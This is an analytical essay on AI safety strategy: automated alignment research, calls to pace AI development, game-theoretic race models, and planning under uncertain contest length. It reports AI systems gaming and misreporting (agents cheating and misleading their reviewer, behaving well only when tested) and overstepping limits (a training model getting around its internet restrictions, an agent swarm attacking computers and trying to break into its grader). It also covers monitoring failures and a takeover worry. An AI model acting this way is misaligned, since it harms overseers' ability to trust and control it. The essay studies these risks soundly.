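Another experiment was closer to what a developer would want. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The trained model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the model's score on that same audit, so the result is weak evidence about failures that the audit doesn't cover.

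That limitation is the main reason not to replace the two-year study with automated researchers. The deception tests measure whether a model under pressure states something it knows to be false, and a model with hidden aims might pass them all. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is new or rare and nobody has built a test for it. Good tests also have to come in sets, because improving a model on a single test did not improve it generally. A developer that cut its evaluation work while waiting for automated researchers would therefore be cutting something those researchers need.

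The experiment also does not show whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some failures may appear only when a model works by itself for days, in which case each attempt to fix them would take far longer than 30 minutes. Safety could then progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. However, Opus 4.8 both did the research and reviewed the suspected cases. The agents also did not try hard to avoid detection, and agents that did might be caught less often.

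Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent on research that has no score to improve. They gave it the central question from each of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 in model fees and access to graphics processors. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. The original authors then graded each of the agent's papers as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

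The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. In the personas project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, often for the same reasons the human reviewers later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

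Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. No human researcher attempted either question under the same six-day limit, and nobody tested what an experienced person could achieve by steering the agents. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the results were specific to one system, and most of the same problems appeared. They plan to test stronger models, which may do better.

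Before the experiments, the researchers asked twelve of their collaborators for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but the agents fixed every problem except one bug in the software that ran them. People who study AI agents for a living had misjudged which part of research was ready for automation, and a manager deciding which researchers to lay off could easily make the same mistake.

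The two experiments suggest that a developer can wait for automation, or already use it, where a good test exists and an agent can try hundreds of fixes. It has much less reason to wait where someone has to decide what to measure or recognise that a promising idea has failed. Most of the work in the developer's two-year study is of the second kind.

Better agents could make the problem harder to see. The reviewers easily recognised that these two papers were bad, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about research that looks convincing and contains a critical error that neither humans nor AI systems notice. This could happen even without sabotage by the AI researchers, because much of alignment research is hard to check. The developer would then train its next model wrongly believing that it had solved the alignment problem. To guard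 against this, it would need people who know the subject well enough to find mistakes in a persuasive paper, and a developer that had cut its long-term safety work would have let those people go.

What humans write down now does seem to influence what AI agents try later in their research, as Nesov expected. Chen and colleagues found that the agents tended to settle on whatever approach dominated the existing literature. In the work on sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods were variations on one approach, which built on a 2023 paper by humans. Without a survey of earlier research, the agents closed about 21 per cent of the gap instead of about 29 per cent, although this comparison rests on single runs. The agents' reliance on existing work also makes Charbel-Raphaël's worry about entrenching bad ideas more plausible.

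One result seems to count against Nesov, but it leaves open whether two years of groundwork on a problem that nobody can yet measure would help. The agents did no better in 30 runs that started from an idea supplied by one of the human researchers than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. However, the agents read the same human research in both cases, and each supplied idea took at most a day's work.

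### Robinson's case for redundancy

In October 2026, David Robinson explained in *The Atlantic* why he had resigned from OpenAI. According to *The Indian Express*, he had spent three and a half years there, helped draft its framework for dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. *Mint* reports that the company's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had already left.

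Robinson thinks that AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, which have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" so that an occasional human error does not lead to disaster (quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He contrasts this with OpenAI's policy of "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. According to *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes, he objects that trial and error makes occasional failures almost certain, that these failures become more serious as models become more capable, and that a bad enough one might leave no chance to try again.

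He gives the recent example of OpenAI, which had improved its security after an incident in the summer involving its autonomous agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system should have shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff.

Redundant safeguards work best when they fail for different reasons. If two independent safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both. If both have the same weakness, the second adds very little. Robinson warns that a model may realise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Ten behavioural tests could all fail in that way, whereas a method that examines the model's internal workings might not. Developing such a method takes years of interpretability research, which is among the first things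 a developer in a hurry would cut.

The comparison with nuclear power is limited because engineers know a great deal about how reactors fail and can design a backup for each kind of failure, while AI developers are still discovering how their systems fail. Robinson's proposals partly allow for this. Mint reports that he wants companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wants new science to ensure, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, that those systems will make safe choices when nobody is watching.

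OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. These measures could make a real difference within months, and pausing does delay the company's work. But they mostly catch bad behaviour after a model has shown it, while Robinson is asking for a reason to trust a model before it has had the chance to misbehave. Nobody knows how long the research needed to provide that reason would take. If OpenAI waited for that research before building anything much stronger, its competitors could keep developing stronger models in the meantime.

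## The case for slowing the contest by agreement

A developer that waits for better safety methods does not protect anyone from what its rivals build in the meantime. For this reason, supporters of an agreement want a rule that binds every competitor, either by limiting speed or by requiring safety measures. They argue that one developer's safety budget changes little as long as the contest rewards speed.

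Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came to favour common limits after years of relying on Anthropic to set an example. The company hoped to start a "race to the top", in which developers would compete on safety. It asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) quotes Amodei's claim that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. By September 2026 he no longer thought this was enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers must also slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

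### The pacing proposals

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded their work. He worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet.

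He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models show such behaviour, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His proposal therefore depends on long-term safety work. A developer that had already dissolved the group behind its two-year study would gain much less from the extra time.

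The plan has three steps, which can overlap. First, each developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's view that companies should start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time.

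More than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It urges the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need, according to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

Amodei added detail on 30 November in an outline of possible legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the outline's main parts. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and the government could block models that failed independent tests. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. For a developer that releases a model every four months, that is half to three quarters of the time between releases.

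Amodei's main competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, all endorsed the general idea of pacing within days or weeks. However, Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not address Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Altman told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried its competitors would not want to coordinate, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*.

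### Opposition to a slowdown

President Trump rejected the proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If the first country to build the most powerful systems gains a lasting advantage, a government that slows its own companies risks giving that advantage away, because domestic law can't bind foreign laboratories. This argument weakens as the country's lead grows, since a six-month delay could erase a two-month lead but not a two-year one. Alberto thinks the leading American companies are far enough ahead of China to slow down safely.

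Amodei shares the concern about China. He wants the United States to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to better protect its models from theft. These measures would make a slowdown safer for the United States, but they also make the offer less attractive to China. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping called the plan a "Cold War playbook", and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

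Other critics fear that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in the lead. This concern has some basis, because in several race models a contest with fewer competitors is safer. A regulator who followed those models could end up helping Anthropic and OpenAI keep newcomers out.

Some people think the proposal is too weak. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. thezvi objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example has pushed others to race, and points out that a company can set a good example from second place.

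### Why competitors race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the basic model of an AI race in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each team's capability determines how fast it could build a transformative AI system if it took no precautions. The team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which slows it down. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system does not cause a disaster.

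Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, and both choose a safety level of 0.8. The stronger team wins by 0.7 to 0.5, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster. The weaker team could win instead by cutting its safety to 0.5, which would raise its score to 0.8. But if the stronger team then cuts its own safety to 0.6, it wins again with 0.9, and the chance of disaster doubles to 40 per cent.

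The result also depends on enmity, the 2016 model's term for how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. A team that would be just as happy for its rival to win has no reason to cut safety. Developers can make losing less painful through a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to share any enormous profits.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to spend more of that total on speed. The race gets faster, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is more likely to cause a catastrophe if it arrives.

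They also find that once the number of firms in the market passes a critical level, a firm's expected value from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

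An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose the winner gains 10 from AGI if all goes well, but AGI has a 25 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 40. The winner's expected payoff is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5, while a firm that stays out as a rival builds AGI expects −10. Each firm would prefer that nobody built it, which would leave everyone at zero, but if somebody will build it, each would rather be the winner.

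The critical size also determines whether giving every firm more resources makes AGI safer or more dangerous. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, they can also make it safer, because firms put some of the extra money into safety. Above the critical size, the effect on safety reverses. A subsidy for computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a market with few developers and increase it in a crowded one.

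Liability might change the incentives without an agreement on speed. *The Suicide Region* (2025) argues that the race stops only if competitors have to bear the losses from ruin themselves. Above a certain level of private liability, waiting is in their interest, and safety research becomes a condition of doing business. But a company cannot pay damages after a catastrophe that destroys it, so liability would have to take effect beforehand, for example through compulsory insurance or penalties for smaller accidents.

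*Against racing to AGI* rejects the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues, among other things, that when one country races, its opponent becomes more likely to race too. If so, slowing down makes the opponent less likely to race, a benefit the usual comparison leaves out. Whether that benefit justifies slowing down depends on how dangerous racing is and how much a competitor loses by slowing alone.

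### When competitors can restrain themselves

Fudenberg and Koh work out when two profit-seeking firms could pace themselves without a government. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is danger only when the most capable system is above the safety level. A catastrophe can then happen at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

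A firm that races moves faster by 1 − g than one that keeps level with safety. If both firms slow down together, each gives up (1 − g)α of growth but avoids (1 − g)β of losses from its rival's progress, for a net loss of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows alone against a rival that always races loses the full (1 − g)α. The firms' choices depend on how these two losses compare with the effective hazard, a single constant rate that summarises the danger of racing.

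| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing |
| Between the two costs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing |

Stable here means that neither firm gains by changing its own behaviour. In the middle range of danger, both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race should race too. An agreement has the best chance of working in this range, because it only has to convince each firm that the other will slow down. When the danger is lower, a firm gains by breaking the agreement, so someone has to enforce it. When the danger is higher, a firm has a reason to slow down even if its rival doesn't.

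Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the two costs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that keep level with safety give up very little speed. This supports funding long-term safety research even when the aim is an agreement. However, safety advances by itself in the model, so the model can't show whether a firm would profit from paying for the research.

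The timing of an agreement also matters, because if capabilities are already far above the safety level, a pause means a long wait during which profits stand still and the danger continues. If the gap is large enough, both firms would rather race, even if they would have paced had they started with a smaller one. A developer that plans to build now and negotiate later could find that it is too late for an agreement.

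Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, some time after building it. The longer this delay, the bigger the lead a firm that cheats can build before the other responds. In part of the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. This supports Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, provided the evaluators can tell rival firms what they find.

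Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. The conclusions differ because their teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond later. A weaker team that knows how far behind it is also knows how much safety to sacrifice. AI developers watch one another for years, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, but they may have no time to respond in the last months before a decisive breakthrough.

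### Racing compared with a common rule

Gan puts numbers on the comparison in a model of three equal developers. It covers the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The catastrophe hazard at each moment is:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

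F is the capability of the most advanced system, h(F) is the danger of having such a system in use, and k(F) × pace is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. S is safety knowledge, which grows by about 0.086 a month when developers use 5 per cent of their computing power for safety. After two years S is about 2.07 and e^(−S) is about 0.13, so a system of a given capability, built at a given pace, is about 13 per cent as dangerous as it would have been at the start.

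Slowing down lets developers learn more before they reach each level of capability, but it also adds danger because they spend longer at each level. In Gan's main case, the benefit of learning outweighs the added danger at the speeds he compares. Without that benefit, neither racing developers nor developers under a common rule would slow down at all.

Each developer weighs the reduction in hazard from another month of delay against what it would lose by waiting. A month's delay reduces the value of the rewards by 0.25 per cent, because later rewards are worth less. If the three developers acted as one, they would accept any delay that cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 per cent a month. A racing developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds (the hazard externality), so its threshold is three times as high, at 0.75 per cent. Delay also reduces its chance of winning the commercial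 prize, which raises the threshold by another 7.5 percentage points. It therefore slows down only if an extra month would cut the hazard by about 8.3 per cent, 33 times the threshold for the group.

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race, with 5% on safety | 50% | 75% |
| All three race, with 25% on safety | 75% | 53.6% |
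| One developer slows to 10% | 10%; rivals 46% | 68% |
| One developer slows to 0.06% | 0.06%; rivals 35% | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 5.8% |

Racing developers complete the period in 18 months, while those under the unlimited common rule take 69. Adding a 25 per cent safety share to that rule would reduce the probability of catastrophe to 4.1 per cent.

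The 69-month rule is far stricter than anything Amodei has proposed. It cuts capability research from half of all computing power to about one part in 1,700. Progress continues only because total computing power doubles every six months in the model, so that by the end this share is larger than the developers' entire supply at the beginning. Amodei's extra year or two looks much more like the rule that allows 12 months' delay, which still leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

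One developer's restraint can greatly reduce the probability of catastrophe, although a common rule would reduce it more. If a single developer almost stops its capability research, it achieves only 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve for all three, but the probability of catastrophe still falls by 18 percentage points. That developer then arrives about four years after its rivals, and by the model's formula its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1 per cent. If it cuts its research to 10 per cent instead, it keeps roughly a 19 per cent chance of winning, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 7 points.

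Rivals may respond to restraint by speeding up. Gan finds that, for small changes, they slow down when the prize is large compared with the value a developer keeps if it loses, and speed up when the prize is smaller. His main case falls exactly on the boundary between the two. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about how rivals respond to a credible commitment.

In Gan's model, developers would also slow to the speed a common rule would set if they all published their capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each one's research would advance the whole industry and add to the danger for everyone, so each would have the same reason to slow down as the three acting together. In practice, companies would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

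As in Gan's model of safety research, the inputs are assumptions about a scenario, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75 per cent risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the same example, the risk is about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan applies that figure to a 12-month pause in capability research, which is his own assumption. He also assumes that developers put half their computing power into capability research, and sets the strength of competition to produce that share. The model therefore can't prove that competition is strong enough to cause such a fast race, but it does show that discounting and the hazard externality alone would not explain a race that fast at this level of danger.

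Gan also runs a case in which racing carries a 25 per cent risk. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 points, compared with 69 in the main case. Competition for the prize accounts for an average of 44 per cent of the gap, down from 65 per cent, and the hazard externality accounts for more of it. Many experts would put the risk below even 25 per cent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, although those do not assume a full-speed race. His method of fitting the contest fails below about 12 per cent, because discounting and the externality are enough to make developers exceed the assumed speed.

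### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, keep an internal team to make sure the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, but it leaves open the possibility of turning these commitments into law later.

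The accord places no limit on speed, so it is not the kind of common rule Gan has in mind. In his model it would not slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much from being early. It could still make the race safer by increasing safety work. If audits led every developer to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Developers would offset part of the benefit by increasing capability research from 50 to 75 per cent.

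That offset is probably too large. With 25 per cent of its computing power on safety and 75 per cent on research, a developer has nothing left for customers. The developers in Gan's model can do this because their goals don't include income from customers, but a real company needs that income to pay for its computers. A duty to spend more on safety might therefore achieve more than it does in the model, even without a speed limit, but it would still achieve far less than the unlimited common rule.

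The accord also does not require companies to publish their audits. Unpublished audits do little to solve the secrecy problem that Fudenberg and Koh describe, because a company still cannot see whether its rivals are holding back.

### How people behave in a race

All these models assume that competitors calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half and earned more points immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round, so players could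 not know which round would be the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, compared with about two for an Unsafe move.

The winner could also lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

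The data supported neither of the two main hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60 per cent. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their moves either.

The evidence about rivalry comes from exploratory analyses that these results prompted. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy unsafe behaviour. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

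The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next. This result was barely statistically significant when the analysis accounted for first-round choices (p = 0.048), and not significant when it did not (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

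The experiment can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival. Each player's risks also fell only on that player, so the experiment leaves out the harm that one party's recklessness can do to others, which is central to the case for a common rule. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, funded part of the work.

The copying is still relevant to an agreement. Players could see each other's last move and were more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had played it. If companies behave similarly, visible restraint could spread just as visible recklessness could. But a game played by a few hundred people for small sums is only weak evidence of how a company's board would behave.

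### Whether there is a race at all

The case for an agreement assumes that the competitors are in a race. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI policy, questioned this assumption in a 2022 essay, *Are You Really in a Race?*, using two examples from nuclear history. The physicist Leo Szilard and others urged the United States to develop an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first, but in 1942 Germany decided against a large-scale effort to build one. In the late 1950s, Daniel Ellsberg and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the American military, believed that the Soviet Union was gaining a large lead in long-range missiles. Ellsberg learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four of these missiles.

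In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it believes the other will. A mistaken belief about a rival can therefore create the race that people fear. If a developer cancels its two-year study because it wrongly thinks its rival will never slow down, the rival may then have a good reason not to slow down.

AI companies clearly compete for customers and release models in quick succession, so Belfield's question applies more to what each believes about the others than to whether they are rivals. Altman worried that competitors would not coordinate, but the heads of three of them soon said publicly that they favoured pacing. Those statements may be insincere, and a government that wrongly concludes that its rival has stopped could suffer serious harm. Szilard could not have known in 1942 what Germany had decided. Developers today could learn more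 about one another than he could about Germany if they allowed embedded evaluators to report how fast each company was actually moving.

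## How long the contest may last, and how much to invest

Until competitors agree to slow down, each has to guess how long the contest will last. Investment takes effort now and returns more later, so it is worthwhile only if the contest lasts long enough. A simple model shows how long is long enough when the end date is known, and what to do when it isn't.

### When the end date is known

Let K be an organisation's capacity, meaning the people and equipment that produce something useful. If the organisation uses all of its capacity for production, it produces K units a year. If it uses all of its capacity to expand, it produces nothing while K grows at a rate g. For an AI developer, the output might be safety checks, and the investment might be training more testers or building tools that make each check faster.

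Suppose the contest will end at a known date T, and a unit of output is worth the same whenever it arrives. Giving up one unit of output at time t adds g units of capacity, which produce g × (T − t) units before the end. The organisation gains if that is more than 1, which is true when the time left is longer than the payback period, 1/g. It should therefore invest everything until one payback period before the end, and then put everything into output.

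With g = 0.5 a year, the payback period is two years. In a five-year contest, the organisation invests for the first three years, and its capacity grows from 1 to e^1.5, or about 4.5. It then produces about 9.0 units in the last two years, compared with 5 if it had never invested. But an organisation that misjudges the end date may still be investing when the contest ends, and so have produced nothing.

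| Contest actually ends after | Output with no investment | Output after investing for three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 0 |
| 3 years | 3 | 0 |
| 4 years | 4 | 4.5 |
| 5 years | 5 | 9.0 |
| 8 years | 8 | 22.4 |

After about 3.9 years, the investor overtakes an organisation that never invested. It can fall behind by at most 3 units, and it gains about 3.5 units a year once it starts producing. Investing therefore looks worthwhile, unless a 3-unit deficit would decide the contest.

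### When the end date is uncertain

Now suppose nobody knows T, but the contest has a constant ending rate r. Its expected remaining length is then 1/r years, however long it has already lasted. Giving up a unit of output today adds g units of capacity, which will be used for 1/r years on average and so return g/r units. Investing yields more than immediate output when g is greater than r, that is, when the payback period is shorter than the expected remaining length.

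Capacity also wears out at some rate d, as staff leave and methods go out of date, and there is some hazard h of a disaster that would stop all work. Including both, investment is worthwhile only if g is greater than r + d + h. If r is 0.2 a year and d and h are each 0.1, the total is 0.4, so investment at g = 0.5 is still worthwhile. If a faster race doubled d and h, the total would rise to 0.6 and the same investment would no longer be worthwhile.

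The rule has an absurd consequence. With a constant ending rate, an organisation faces the same choice every year, so one that should invest now should keep investing forever and never produce anything. For example, with g = 0.5, r = 0.2 and no decay or disaster, an organisation that produces from the start expects 5 units of output. If it invests for three years first, it expects 12.3 units, but there is a 45 per cent chance that the contest ends before it produces any. If it invests for ten years, it expects 100 units, with an 86 per cent chance of producing none. The average keeps rising because a few very long contests with enormous output outweigh all those that end before the organisation starts producing.

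Allowing for diminishing returns corrects part of this. A testing team can't keep doubling every 17 months, because it runs out of good recruits and experienced people to train them. Suppose the return on investment falls as capacity grows, so that g = 0.5/K. A unit invested adds half a unit of capacity at first, but only a quarter once capacity has doubled. The organisation should stop investing when g has fallen to the ending rate of 0.2, which happens after three years, when capacity is 2.5. Its expected output is then 6.9 units, compared with 5 if it had not invested. This is a much smaller gain than the linear model suggested.

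An organisation also has to survive while it invests. An army that sends all its soldiers to build factories will lose before the factories open. If investing everything raises the ending rate from 0.2 to 0.6 while the investment lasts, then doing so at g = 0.5 is a mistake, though it would be worthwhile if the rate stayed at 0.2. The organisation has to produce enough to stay in the contest and can invest only what is left. If it needs 0.6 units a year out of an initial capacity of 1, its capacity after three years is 2.4, compared with 4.5 if it could invest everything. For a developer, the minimum includes the release checks that keep the catastrophe hazard down, as well as the products that keep it in business.

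### When the contest outlasts the plan

Organisations seldom know the ending rate either. Suppose a contest is equally likely to have an ending rate of 1 a year or 0.1 a year. It would last one year on average in the first case and ten in the second, so its expected length is 5.5 years.

If the contest is still going after two years, it is probably a long one. A short contest had only a 14 per cent chance of lasting that long, while a long one had an 82 per cent chance, so the odds are now about six to one that this is a long contest. The organisation should now expect the contest to last about another 8.7 years, which is longer than it expected on the first day.

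The return in this example depends on how long the new capacity will be in use on average, which is 5.5 years, so each unit invested returns 2.75. A planner who prepares only for the likelier case would wrongly reject the investment, because it takes two years to pay back and there is a 52 per cent chance that the contest ends within that time. A planner who averages the two ending rates would also reject it, because the average, 0.55, is higher than g = 0.5.

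Assuming that a contest will be short can lead a government to repeat the same mistake. If it expects to win within a year, it will turn down a factory that takes two years to pay for itself, and it will do so again the next year if it still expects to win within a year. After five years of this, it will have produced 5 units instead of 9, even though each decision looked reasonable. It would do better to set a date in advance for reconsidering everything it turned down if the contest is still going.

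A developer can follow that advice only if it has deferred its two-year study and kept the researchers, because it takes time to get evidence that a contest is long.

### How long wars last

Wars are the contests with the best records. In *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985*, Bennett and Stam (1996) estimated how the speed at which a war ends depends on features such as strategy, terrain, the two sides' capabilities and their types of government. Strategic and material conditions mattered more than the type of government, while mobilisation and surprise made little difference on average. They also found that wars "are not duration dependent", meaning that a war with given features becomes no more or less likely to end as it goes on.

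This supports the assumption of a constant ending rate, and it fits the example of short and long contests, where each contest has a constant rate and only the planner's estimate changes. It also means a planner can learn something about how long a war will last before the fighting starts, by looking at the terrain and the strategies. *Revisiting predictions of war duration* corrects errors in the model's originally reported accuracy, but finds that the model still predicts significantly better than a naive one.

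*Durations of wars* (freerangestats.info, 2026), an analysis by a self-described amateur who published his code, uses a standard dataset of wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The shortest war lasted four days, and the longest, the main phase of the Vietnam War, lasted 3,734. The median was 139 days, but a few long wars raised the mean to 408. A munitions works that took a year to pay for itself would therefore have been worth building on average, even though most of the wars would have ended before it broke even.

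By the same analysis, half of the wars that reach 74 days last at least 261 days in total, though the range is very wide, with an 80 per cent prediction interval of 95 to 1,752 days. The typical time remaining thus rises from 139 days at the start of a war to 187 days after two and a half months. Wars did not get noticeably longer or shorter over the period, so the older ones are still some guide.

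The answer depends heavily on how people count a war's length. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses the same dataset but reports that only about half of the wars lasted no more than two years, and that the longest lasted 11. It probably counts every calendar year in which a war was fought, since the Vietnam War lasted 3,734 days, a little over ten years, but spanned 11 calendar years. *How Does It End?* (2022), from the Washington research institution CSIS, uses different data, covering conflicts since 1946. It found that 26 per cent of wars between states ended within 30 days and another 25 per cent within a year, but those that lasted longer than a year went on for more than a decade on average, often as sporadic clashes. A munitions planner would want to know when heavy fighting will stop, but a planner deciding whether to train officers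 may care more about when the hostility will end.

Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CSIS published an analysis listing earlier Russian and Soviet campaigns that had lasted between two days and three months, including the 13-day campaign in Georgia in 2008. A planner who relied on those cases would have expected the war to end by the summer. But CSIS also warned that the war could become protracted if neither side made concessions. The war entered its fifth year on 24 February 2026 and has since outlasted the First World War, as Saradzhyan (2026) notes.

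Wars may last longer when the sides are less sure of the outcome. *How initiators end their wars*, a statistical study of 104 wars between 1816 and 1991, reports support for this idea, and for the prediction that the stronger a state is when it starts a war, the more slowly it revises its expectations. If so, the states with the most to invest may also be the slowest to recognise that they should invest it.

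### How long the race to build AI may last

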